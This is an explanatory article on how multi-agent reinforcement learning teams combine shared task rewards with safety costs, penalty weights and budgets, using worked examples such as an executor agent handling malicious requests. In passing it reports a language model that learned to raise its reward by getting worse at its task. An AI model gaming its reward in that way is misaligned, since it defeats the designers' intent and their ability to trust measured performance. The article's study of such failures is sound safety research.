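# Shared rewards and safety penalties in multi-agent reinforcement learning

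## Teams of learning agents, task rewards and safety costs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs, called agents, by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be robots carrying a load, programs defending a computer network, or language models that hand work to one another. The designer of a team usually gives every agent the same reward, a single number that rises when the team completes its task. Completing the task is rarely all the designer wants. A team can finish quickly by scraping its load along a wall, or by following every request it receives, including an attacker's. The designer therefore records such violations in a second number, the safety cost, and either caps it or multiplies it by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The team still gains from violations if the penalty weight is too low, and may do best by not working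 at all if it is too high.

### A single agent

At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. In the work covered here, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training changes the network's parameters so that the agent collects more reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), even if that means less immediate reward.

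The quantity that training tries to increase is the expected return, a sum in which each later reward shrinks by another factor of γ, the discount factor:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also reduces the weight of later harm. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for about 0.13 as much as an immediate one, even though it does the same damage to the robot.

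If the agent observes the full state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Usually the agent observes only part of the state, which makes the problem harder, and it is then called a partially observable Markov decision process. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it, and many corridors look alike, so it has to remember where it has been.

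### A team with one reward

The cooperative version is called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes one step of it. All agents choose actions at the same time, each using only its own observations so far. Their combined actions, called the joint action, change the state. Each agent then gets a new observation of its own, and all of them share one reward, which makes them a team. Because their observations are separate, no agent can count on knowing what the others know.

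Splitting the view among the agents makes the problem much harder. A fully observed problem can be solved exactly in time polynomial in its size. For one agent with a partial view, the time is essentially exponential, and for a team of such agents it is, in the worst case, essentially doubly exponential, so nobody solves realistic team problems exactly. This matters for safety because when a trained team behaves badly, the cause may be the reward or a learning method that never found the good policy the reward favoured. A single team reward also carries little information about which agent earned it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

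### A cost and a budget

A constrained Markov game adds two things to the cooperative game: a cost function c, which is never negative, and a budget d. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, define the expected return and the expected cost of a joint policy π in the same form,

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the joint action. The team's problem is then to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d. Their motivating case is three warehouse robots carrying one rigid payload past an obstacle. If the payload hits the obstacle, the cost belongs to the team, since the crash came from the combined push of all three and no robot's action caused it alone. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* uses the same structure for two four-legged robots that carry a load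 together, with one reward and one cost for the pair.

The budget limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of any particular episode. If c counts collisions and d is 0.1 per episode, a team that collides once every ten episodes is within budget. Only d = 0 rules out violations, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if it is practically always zero. Several groups don't discount the cost. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, discount the reward but simply add up the cost over an episode. Zheng and colleagues do the same in their own method, although they give the discounted formula as the general one. That seems the right choice wherever a late violation does as much damage as an early one.

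*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* traces the constrained Markov game to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000 on agents that compete under constraints. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended it to fully cooperative teams with neural-network policies. Their agents share one reward, but each has its own cost limits and its own cost functions, which depend on the state and that agent's own action. They call a joint policy feasible if it meets every limit. An agent's action can still affect other agents' costs later. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the traffic it causes can soon be dangerous for other cars.

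The benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium (2023)* adopted the same per-agent form. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues wrote in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) that the literature typically gave each agent its own constraint and had yet to examine the benefits of team constraints, so evidence about costs shared by a whole team is recent. Shmueli and Shperberg combine the two forms by recording a cost for each agent and defining the team cost as the mean. In a team of five, one agent's collision then adds 0.2 to the team cost, where a plain count would add 1, so a budget of 1 can be strict in one paper and loose in another.

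### A ceiling or a price

Instead of setting a budget, the designer can subtract the cost from the reward and train on the result:

maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)

Here λ is the penalty weight, in units of task reward per unit of cost. Any method that can maximise a reward can maximise this penalised reward. Some papers write the penalty as λ(J_C − d), but when λ is fixed, the extra term λd is the same for every policy and does not change which policy is best.

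The two objectives express different wishes. Under the ceiling, a violation beyond the budget is unacceptable however much it would earn, and a team already inside the budget gains nothing by becoming safer still. Under the price, every violation is for sale, and every violation avoided is worth something. An invented case with three policies and a budget of 1 makes the difference concrete:

| Policy | Return J_R | Cost J_C | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 |
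|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Under the cost limit, the medium policy is best because it has the higher return of the two policies that stay within the limit. With a penalty weighted by λ, the fast policy is best when λ is below 2, and the slow policy is best when λ is above 2. No value of λ makes the medium policy best.

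A single agent can get round this by choosing at random at the start of each episode, playing fast a third of the time and slow otherwise, which gives a return of 8 at an average cost of exactly 1. Agents that act separately can't all follow the same random choice unless they have a common signal. Shmueli and Shperberg note that when each agent has its own policy, the best policy under a penalty may not be the best policy under the constraint, even with the best penalty weight λ. They still train with a penalty, as does nearly everyone else, using either a λ fixed in advance or a multiplier, which is a λ adjusted during training to bring the cost towards the budget.

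### How the agents learn

Most methods for training these teams are policy-gradient methods. The agents play some episodes, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that turned out well more probable and those that turned out badly less probable. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from the current situation, and an action's advantage is how far its return exceeds that estimate. If the critic estimates a return of 5 and the action leads to 7, the advantage is 2, and the action becomes more probable.

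Large gradient steps tend to ruin a policy because the advantages are estimated under the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms (2017)* introduced PPO to address this. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not improve the training objective any further.

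Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) studied MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Each agent's policy takes only that agent's observation as input, while the critic may use information about the whole team. This works because the critic is needed only during training. This is an example of centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where all the information is available, but the trained agents can use only their own observations and whatever messages the designer permits.

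Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO matched or beat established methods in most of the cooperative games they tried. The central critic often made little difference. A variant whose critic, like the policies, receives only local observations came within a few points of MAPPO on most maps of the battle game StarCraft. However, on one large map, where 27 units fight 30, the variant's median win rate was 69.5%, compared with 93.8% for MAPPO.

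Giving the critic more information can make learning worse. Amato argues that a critic that reads the true state instead of the agents' histories is biased when the agents see only part of that state. In his example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for noisy hints before opening one. The critic already has the tiger's position as an input, so listening never raises its estimate, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. The same bias would be a problem for any team whose safety depends on checking before acting.

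To account for safety costs, Zheng and colleagues estimate a cost advantage, A_C, alongside the reward advantage, A_R, and update the policy on A_R − λA_C. The update therefore favors an action only if its extra reward exceeds λ times its extra cost. Shmueli and Shperberg first rescale both advantages to have the same spread, so their weight of 1 equates one standard deviation of cost advantage with one of reward advantage, rather than one violation with one unit of reward. Published weights therefore can't always be read as the reward subtracted per unit of cost, and comparing them across papers needs care.

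Many of these teams also use parameter sharing, in which several agents use one network as their policy. Each agent gives the network its own observation, and the network trains on all the agents' experience, which speeds up learning. Yu and colleagues share parameters wherever the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. However, two agents with the same observation get the same action probabilities, even when the task needs them to act differently. The usual fix is to add an agent identifier to each observation. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a shared network with such identifiers can converge to optimal policies, and extended the idea to agents with different kinds of observations and actions.

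Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, found that the benefit of sharing parameters indiscriminately depended heavily on the environment, and they proposed sharing only among agents with similar abilities and goals. When agents share parameters, a safety penalty for one agent's violation also changes the network that all the others use.

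### Accidents and attacks

A collision is an accident, whereas somebody causes a security violation deliberately, by gaining access to a machine or planting an instruction that an agent then obeys. The constrained Markov game can model both because its definition of a violation does not depend on intent. It requires only that the designer can determine from the state and the joint action whether a violation has happened, and that violations have some average frequency under a given policy.

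Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, treat the attacker as part of the environment, so that a team of network defenders faces an ordinary cooperative problem. Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*, describe games in which the chance that a system becomes compromised depends on the moves of attacker and defender together. If the attacker's policy is fixed, its moves are one more source of randomness, and the formulas carry over to security unchanged. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), five agents maximise their mean reward while keeping each of several operational costs within a budget, and the penalised form has one weight per cost.

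Unlike a wall in a robot's path, an attacker may not stay fixed, and may well look for the requests or machines that a trained team handles worst. A measured cost within budget is evidence about the attacks that the team met in training or testing. If the attacker adapts, the frequency of violations can change even though the team's policy has not. Landolt and colleagues also describe models in which the attacker is a learning agent with its own reward. These models address the problem more directly but lose the simplicity of a purely cooperative game.

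### Two agents and a stream of requests

A team of two agents is enough to show most of the difficulties. One agent, the reader, reads incoming requests, and the other, the executor, executes or skips each one. Executing a request earns the team a reward of 1, and skipping it earns 0. Ten percent of the requests are malicious. Executing a malicious request still earns 1, but it also counts as one violation, so its safety cost is 1. The safety cost is 0 in every other case.

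The state includes whether a request is malicious. The executor does not read the requests, so it depends on the reader agent for any information about this. Both agents receive the same reward and the same cost, although only the executor's action can directly produce either.

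## Ways to write safety into a team's reward

The request example has only one executor, so it is clear how to count violations. Suppose instead that five agents each execute or skip their own requests, with no reader to help them. The designer now has to combine the five agents' violations into one number, choose when to apply the penalty, and decide which agents receive it. Some of these choices change the team's behaviour as much as a fivefold change in λ would.

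### Combining the agents' costs

Let rᵢ be the task reward that agent i earns at a step, and cᵢ the cost of its own violations. The usual rules for a team of N agents are:

- Sum: c = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N
- Mean: c = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N
- Charge once: c = 1 if any cᵢ is above 0, and otherwise c = 0

If three of the five agents execute a malicious request at the same step, the team's penalty is 3λ under the sum, 0.6λ under the mean, and λ if the team receives a single penalty however many agents commit violations. The sum adds λ for every violation, while the mean adds λ/N, so under the mean the penalty per violation shrinks as the team grows. A single penalty adds nothing for violations after the first. This suits a harm that is complete as soon as any agent causes it, such as leaking a password that all five agents hold, but it is a poor fit for a computer network, where an attacker who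 controls four machines can do more damage than one who controls a single machine.

Some costs, such as the payload collisions of Zheng and colleagues, apply to the whole team, so there are no individual costs to add up. When costs apply to single agents, the designer has to know how the simulator records them. Shmueli and Shperberg allow for environments that assign each agent the cost of its own collisions and for environments that assign every agent the whole team cost. If the simulator records one collision as a cost for all five agents on a team, that collision counts five times as much as it would if recorded only for the agent that collided, whether the costs are summed or averaged.

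### Changing the penalty weight by accident

Trouble starts when the designer combines rewards by one rule and costs by another. Suppose the code averages the task rewards of five agents but sums their costs:

R = (r₁ + … + r₅)/5 − λ(c₁ + … + c₅)

R = (1/5) × [(r₁ + … + r₅) − 5λ(c₁ + … + c₅)]

The two lines are equal. The factor of 1/5 in front of the brackets scales everything and doesn't affect which policy is best. Inside the brackets, the penalty for each violation is 5λ, so a designer who sets λ = 4 is training with an effective λ of 20. In the request example, executing unread requests stops being worthwhile for the team once the effective λ exceeds 10, because the expected penalty of 0.1λ is then larger than the reward of 1. The team therefore skips every request, although the designer expected it to work. Summing the rewards and averaging the costs divides the effective λ by five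 instead.

Software makes this mistake easy. The training library EPyMARL sums the agents' rewards by default and offers the mean as an option, according to Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0*. Another library, BenchMARL, takes the mean in its code for QMIX, a method that needs one common reward. If each agent's penalty is already part of its own reward, the library combines both by the same rule and λ is unchanged. A designer who keeps the cost separate, as constrained methods require, has to check that the same rule applies to both. *Co2PO* (2026) follows the convention of SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning methods. It averages both reward and cost over the agents at each step and then sums over time, so λ stays as the designer set it.

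The effective λ can also change with how often agents receive the task reward. If an agent earns its goal reward at every step it spends at the goal, and not just on arrival, the penalty becomes smaller relative to the total task reward. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) reports lower collision rates in a three-agent test when agents received the goal reward only once. The paper attributes this to better learning, but a larger effective λ may have contributed.

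One way to make λ independent of team size is to divide the cost by the largest value it could take. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) do this in *s3*, where they penalize teams of language models for the text they generate. A team that uses half its total allowance gets the same penalty whether it has four members or sixteen. The rule is more doubtful for safety costs, because a collision does the same damage in a team of fifty as in a team of five, but dividing by team size makes the penalty for it ten times smaller.

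### What to record and when to charge for it

A cost can count violations, measure how bad they are, or record only the worst moment. The choice can reverse the ranking of two episodes. In this invented case, robots carrying a load either scrape a wall lightly for 20 steps, with a severity of 0.1 at each step, or hit it once with a severity of 1.5:

| Cost for the episode | Light scraping | One hard impact |
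|---|---|---|
| Number of steps in violation | 20 | 1 |
| Total severity | 2 | 1.5 |
| Severity at the worst moment | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 if any violation occurred | 1 | 1 |

A team penalized for each step of contact with a wall would rather hit it hard and bounce off than scrape along it. If only the worst moment counts, the team learns to avoid the hard impact but has little reason to avoid scraping. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It adds up the task's running costs over agents and time but applies the safety constraint to the worst moment, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one dangerous state.

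An average can also hide the worst case. In *VISTA*, Leiva-Vélez, Claudio Quiros and colleagues (2026) trained sensors to track objects in orbit, with a reward that rose as the average uncertainty about the objects' positions fell. With small catalogues and fixed ground sensors, the trained policies neglected the objects whose positions were least certain, so the group added terms for the worst-tracked objects. For a team of four sensors of different types, the weights were 0.50 for the average, 0.40 for the worst 5% of objects and 0.10 for the single worst object. A safety cost averaged over many machines or road segments can lead to the same neglect.

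The designer can penalize each violation when it happens or subtract all the penalties at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the total is the same. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 20 of a 200-step episode has a weight of 0.82 if the penalty is immediate and 0.13 if it comes at the end, so waiting cuts the effective λ to about a sixth. Immediate penalties also make learning easier because they come right after the actions that caused them. Some penalties can't be computed until the episode ends, such as one for its worst moment, although the designer can penalize each new maximum as it occurs.

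### Shared, individual and mixed rewards

The reward that agent i receives can depend on the whole team's results, on its own, or on a mixture:

- Fully shared: Rᵢ = (r₁ + … + r_N) − λ(c₁ + … + c_N)
- Individual: Rᵢ = rᵢ − λcᵢ
- Own task reward, penalties split equally: Rᵢ = rᵢ − (λ/N)(c₁ + … + c_N)

Splitting the penalties weakens them. Suppose an agent gains 1 by executing an unread request, but one time in ten also causes a violation. The violation brings the team a penalty of λ, of which the agent's share is only λ/5. The agent's expected gain is 1 − 0.1 × λ/5, or 1 − λ/50, so it stops executing unread requests only when λ exceeds 50, compared with 10 under the fully shared reward.

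| Reward of each of the five agents | Expected gain from executing | Agent stops when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards, summed costs | 1 − 0.1λ | 10 |
| Averaged rewards, summed costs | 0.2 − 0.1λ | 2 |
| Summed rewards, averaged costs | 1 − 0.02λ | 50 |
| Own reward, own cost | 1 − 0.1λ | 10 |
| Own reward, equal share of all costs | 1 − 0.02λ | 50 |

The threshold of 50 appears in two designs, for different reasons. With summed rewards and averaged costs, the agents share one objective, and a λ below 50 means the designer has set the penalty too low. When agents keep their own rewards and split the costs, they face a social dilemma, in which each agent's best choice leaves everyone worse off. At λ = 30, executing one request gains the agent 0.4 on average and lowers the return of each of the other four by 0.6. If all five do it, each ends up with −2, compared with 0 if none do.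 Raising λ above 50 removes the dilemma for five agents, but with 100 agents λ would have to exceed 1,000.

Individual rewards get the threshold right here because each agent receives the full penalty for its own violations. They fail when one agent's action leads to a violation that the simulator records against a teammate, for example when an executor obeys an instruction that opens another agent's machine to an attacker. They also need a rule for dividing joint results. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares a shared reward with individual rewards proportional to the damage each agent contributes. A simulator can easily count that damage, but there is no such count for each robot's share when three robots push a payload into a wall together.

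Other mixtures share reward and penalty in the same proportion. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, test a scheme called reward exchange, where each agent keeps a fraction s of its individual reward uᵢ and gives the rest to its teammates in equal parts:

Uᵢ = s·uᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × (sum of the other agents' uⱼ)

At s = 1 the rewards are individual, and at s = 1/N every agent receives the same amount. If uᵢ already includes agent i's penalties, the threshold in the request example stays at 10 for every s above 0.

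Guo and colleagues tested several degrees of reward sharing in games where individual and collective interests conflict. In Clean Up, apples grow for everyone only if somebody cleans a river. Agents with individual rewards earned nothing, while those with a fully shared reward earned an average return of 970. The best result, 1,780, came when a teammate's reward counted half as much as an agent's own, although results varied widely between training runs. In Gift Refinement, where agents profit by giving tokens to each other, full sharing earned 505 and the next-highest degree of sharing earned 342. These games have no safety penalty, but the results show that the best degree of sharing depends on the task.

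Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte (2025), in *Cooperative Patrol Routing*, chose a fixed mixture for simulated police patrols: each patrol's reward is the team total plus its own contribution a second time. They wanted to discourage lazy agents, which wait for others to do the work. The benchmark in Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* shares the task reward but not the penalties. All agents receive a reward G for covering a set of landmarks, and each loses 1 for every collision kᵢ of its own:

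Rᵢ = (1 − ρ)G − ρkᵢ

The setting ρ acts as a penalty weight of λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 at the default ρ = 0.5 and 4 at ρ = 0.8. Both agents are penalized for a collision, but each takes only its own penalty into account, which is half the total.

### A shared reward for traffic control

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments*, trained a team to manage a simulated 18-kilometre expressway in Changchun, China. Its most dangerous parts are weaving segments, where vehicles joining the road cross the paths of vehicles leaving it. Nine agents set speed limits for particular lanes and three control how quickly vehicles enter from the ramps. Every two minutes, all twelve receive the same reward:

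R = average of (−ω₁·CR − ω₂·J_eff − ω₃·J_queue) + ω_smooth·R_smooth

The average covers the five-second steps within the two minutes, and the terms are:

- CR is the predicted crash risk in the weaving segments, a probability between 0 and 1.
- J_eff is minus the average speed as a fraction of the maximum, so faster traffic raises the reward.
- J_queue is the time that vehicles spend waiting on the ramps.
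- R_smooth is negative and grows in size with abrupt changes in speed limits or ramp flow, and with differences between neighbouring limits on the same lane, which can cause rear-end collisions.

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are in the ratio 1 : 5 : 0.2. Ma and colleagues chose this ratio partly to bring quantities with different units to a similar size, so it is a poor guide to priorities. Taken literally, it would make raising the average speed by a tenth of the maximum worth as much as cutting the predicted crash risk by 50 percentage points.

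They gave every agent the same reward to prevent "destructive, self-interested local games". For example, a ramp agent rewarded only for shortening its own queue could empty it onto a crowded road and leave other agents to deal with the crash risk. Simulated collisions fell from 312 without any control to 25. It is unclear how much the shared reward contributed, because a separate planner with almost the same objective issued baseline commands, and none of the comparison schemes used individual rewards.

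The reward includes the predicted risk of a collision, but not actual collisions. The risk model ranks a dangerous moment above a safe one more than 70% of the time for every segment, and more than 80% of the time for most. The agents could in principle have learned to exploit the model's errors, so it is reassuring that collisions, which the simulator counted separately, fell.

### Gated rewards

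When the designer subtracts a penalty, a team can make up for a violation by completing more work. A gated reward rules this out by paying for the task only if no violation occurred:

R = T × (1 − V)

Here T is the task reward for the episode, and V is 1 if any agent committed a violation and 0 otherwise. Since R also equals T − T × V, a gate subtracts the whole task reward when there is a violation, so the designer has no λ to set. The reward never falls below zero as long as T doesn't, so a team can't do better by refusing to work, as it can under a large λ. *RLVP* (2026) shows the extreme case of a large λ for a single agent. Training on a penalty with no task reward brought task success to zero in every run, while training on the task reward alone left high violation rates.

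A gate's weakness is that it gives a team no reason to be careful when its reward would be 0 anyway. After one violation, further violations carry no extra penalty. If the gate were applied to each request separately, the reward would be 0 whether the team executed a malicious request or skipped it, so even an executor that recognised the attack would have no reason to refuse.

Gating a whole episode works better. Suppose an executor has 20 requests that it can't read. Its best plan is to execute nine or ten and skip the rest, for an expected reward of about 3.5, with a more than 60% chance of at least one violation. An executor that could recognise malicious requests would expect 18. The gate therefore rewards good information heavily, but it doesn't stop blind execution, whereas subtraction with λ above 10 would. Subtracting a penalty for each violation, as well as gating the task reward,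 would also penalise violations after the first.

A gate may also take effect partway through an episode. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), a violation fixes the reward at zero or a negative constant for the rest of the episode. If the constant is zero, the agent keeps the reward it has already earned and loses almost nothing for a violation near the end.

Some designers apply other reward terms only when the task succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that had learned to raise its reward by getting worse at its task. This stopped once the model received credit for desired behaviours only when its answers were correct. Jha and colleagues penalise a team for its text only if it succeeds, because penalising failing teams would encourage them to quit early. A safety penalty should apply whether or not the team succeeds, since failing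 teams could otherwise commit violations without losing reward.

*What Broke & Why* also warns that a gate that hardly ever opens gives the learner nothing to learn from. Large teams are especially prone to this problem. If five agents each execute 20 unread requests, they avoid a violation in only about one of every 38,000 episodes.

### What sharing solves and what it leaves open

If all agents receive the same reward, none can gain by harming the team. The designer doesn't need to foresee how one agent might gain by harming another, or work out which agent caused which outcome. In Harvest: Open, one of the games Guo and colleagues used, agents with individual rewards pick the last apples in a patch, and the apples never grow back. Their average return was 67, compared with 420 for agents with a fully shared reward.

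A shared penalty gives each agent only a weak signal about who did what. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every agent learns from the same team reward, the variance of the learning signal grows linearly with team size. If λ is 10 and each agent independently has a 10% chance of executing an unread request at each step, an agent's own violation lowers the shared reward by 10. Its teammates' violations make that reward fluctuate with a standard deviation of 6 when there are four teammates and about 30 when there are 99.

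How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that individual rewards beat a shared one, but by a smaller margin when the drones obtained rewards easily. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that on StarCraft benchmarks, PPO trained on the team reward alone has matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution. Rewards in StarCraft are frequent, though, whereas a nearly safe team rarely commits violations, so a shared safety penalty may well be harder to learn from than a shared task reward.

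Sharing does not improve the measurement of the cost. If the log omits half of the malicious requests that the agents execute, the expected penalty halves and the threshold in the request example doubles from 10 to 20. Agents can also score well together on a poor measure. In an early version of their reward, Palma-Borda and colleagues added up the crime levels of the places under surveillance at each moment, and all the patrols moved to one high-crime spot and stayed there. After the researchers divided each place's value by its number of visits, the patrols gathered in one high-crime area instead.

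## What a fixed penalty weight does to task completion and safety

Even when the designer records violations correctly and combines costs and rewards by the same rule, they still have to choose a value for λ. The simplest practice is to set it before training and keep it constant. How much that value improves safety, and how much it reduces task completion, depends on which policies are available to the team and which of them training can find.

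### All requests or none

In the request example, suppose the reader passes nothing on, so every request looks the same to the executor. Executing a request is then worth 1 − 0.1λ on average, as before, and skipping it is worth 0. If the executor executes each request with probability p, the expected score per request is p(1 − 0.1λ). This is linear in p, so the team scores highest by executing every request (p = 1) when λ is below 10 and none (p = 0) when λ is above 10.

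Suppose the designer accepts violations on at most 5% of requests. Executing a share p of the requests causes violations on 0.1p of all requests, so the best policy within the limit executes half, for a return of 0.5 per request. No fixed λ makes this policy the only optimum. At λ = 9.9, the reward is highest when the team executes every request, which causes twice the permitted violations. At λ = 10.1, it is highest when the team executes none. At exactly 10, every value of p scores 0, so the reward does not steer training towards p = 0.5.

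The threshold for λ is 1 divided by the share of requests that are malicious, which the designer may not know and an attacker can change. When 10% of requests are malicious, the threshold is 10, so a team trained with λ = 15 should skip every request. If attackers cut the share to 5%, the threshold rises to 20, and a team retrained with the same λ should execute every request, raising its violation rate from zero to 5%.

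Trained teams won't show such a clean jump. At λ = 9, executing a request gains 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so it takes about 700 executions for the standard error of the average gain to fall to 0.1. Near the threshold, training runs with the same λ can therefore end up almost anywhere between executing every request and executing none.

### Where a straight line touches the frontier

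The same reasoning applies to any task. Each policy the team could follow is a point on a graph with safety cost on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical axis. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy has a higher return at the same or lower cost. Policies with equal penalised scores J_R − λJ_C lie on a straight line of slope λ, and maximising the score means sliding that line up as far as it can go while still touching the set of points. A fixed weight can therefore select only points where a straight line touches the frontier from above.

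A larger λ makes the line steeper and moves the point of contact towards fewer violations, or leaves it where it was. So if violations rise when the designer raises λ, either training failed to find the best policy or the measurement is noisy.

In the request example, the frontier is a single straight line of slope 10, which explains the sudden switch. More information breaks the line into pieces. Suppose each request shows which of four equally busy sources it came from, and that 1% of requests from source A are malicious, 4% from B, 10% from C and 25% from D. Overall, 10% are still malicious. The executor should accept a source whenever λ is below 1 divided by that source's malicious share:

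| Sources accepted | Return per request | Violation rate | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 100 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.25% | 25 to 100 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 1.25% | 10 to 25 |
| A, B, C | 0.75 | 3.75% | 4 to 10 |
| All four | 1 | 10% | below 4 |

Under the 5% budget, the best policy accepts A, B, C and a fifth of the requests from D, for a return of 0.80. A fixed weight between 4 and 10 comes close, with a return of 0.75. When all requests looked alike, the best policy within the budget earned 0.50, but the only policy within the budget that a fixed weight could single out earned 0. So a fixed weight falls furthest short of the best policy when agents can't tell safe work from unsafe work. Warnings from the reader would help because they would let agents make that distinction.

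Some frontiers have dents, as in the earlier example, where the medium policy returned 7.5 at a cost of 1 but the straight line from the slow policy to the fast one passes through 8 at that cost. For any λ, either the slow or the fast policy has a higher penalized return than the medium one, so trying finer values of λ doesn't help.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) use no penalty weight in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. Their method searches for the most demanding task target that a joint policy can meet while staying within the safety limit. Extra task return can't make up for a violation, so the search can also find policies that lie in dents in the frontier. With a budget of 1, the same search over the three policies would return the medium one.

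### When mixing policies fills the gaps

A single agent can fill a dent in the set of achievable points by choosing at random between two policies, as in the earlier case. If it observes the full state, it can reach the same averages by randomising each action instead. The set then has no dents, and for every budget there is some λ at which the best policy within the budget is also a best policy under the penalty. That policy usually ties with others, as at λ = 10 in the request example, so a designer who wants the mixture has to set the proportions directly or let training move λ back and forth across the threshold.

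Mixing fails if the deployed policy is deterministic. Designers often train a policy that samples its actions, then deploy it so that it always takes the most probable one. An executor that has learned to execute with probability 0.51 will then execute everything, and its violation rate will rise from about 5% to 10%.

Agents that act separately face another obstacle, because their random choices may not match. Suppose two robots carry a load and each can move fast or slowly. If both move fast, the return is 10 at a safety cost of 2. If both move slowly, the return is 7 at a cost of 0.5. If they differ, the load slips, and the return is 2 at a cost of 3. If the robots share one random choice that comes up fast a third of the time, they average a return of 8 at a cost of 1. If each chooses independently with the same odds, they differ in four episodes out of nine and average a return of 5.1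 at a cost of 1.8, which is worse on both measures than always moving slowly. Giving both robots the same random seed before each episode is a simple fix, if the designer allows it.

A mixture also meets the budget only on average. The robots with the shared choice incur twice the permitted cost in a third of their episodes. That may be acceptable for light scrapes, but few operators of a computer network would accept obeying a random half of their attackers. When a violation is that serious, the designer probably wants none at all, so the all-or-nothing behaviour of a fixed weight is less of a problem.

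### When a finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe

Suppose that at least one policy never causes a violation, and that the designer wants only such policies. Let G be the largest amount of task return that any policy can gain over the best safe policy, and let η be the smallest probability with which any unsafe policy causes a violation during an episode. If each violation has a cost of 1, an unsafe policy gains at most G and loses at least λη. It scores below the best safe policy whenever

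λ > G/η

and every optimal policy is then safe. For example, if unsafe behaviour can add at most 5 to the return, and every unsafe policy causes a violation in at least one episode in 100, any weight above 500 is enough. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a result of this kind for a team of two with a shared reward. If the designer discounts costs, the smallest discounted cost has to take the place of η, because late violations lower the score by less.

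*Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, for a single agent in its setting, some finite penalty is always large enough to make every optimal policy safe, although designers often can't compute the smallest such penalty. Raising λ beyond that point leaves the best policy unchanged. If a team under a huge penalty stops working even though a safe way to do the task exists, training has failed to find the best policy, because working safely would still earn more reward than stopping.

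The ratio G/η is a cautious bound, because λ only has to exceed the largest ratio of gain to cost among the unsafe policies. In the request example, η can be arbitrarily small, since an executor that accepts one request in a million has only a minute chance of a violation. But the gain shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 10.

The guarantee breaks down when violations can become arbitrarily rare and the gain shrinks more slowly than their probability. Take a team of robots that earns 7 at a crawl and never collides. Going faster by an amount s adds s to the return and causes a collision with probability s². The score is

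7 + s − λs²

which is highest at s = 1/(2λ), where the collision probability is 1/(4λ²). At λ = 10 the robots collide in one episode in 400, and at λ = 100 in one episode in 40,000. No finite weight brings the probability to zero, because the first small increase in speed adds almost no risk. For many purposes one collision in 40,000 episodes is good enough, and the harder problem is to confirm so low a rate by testing.

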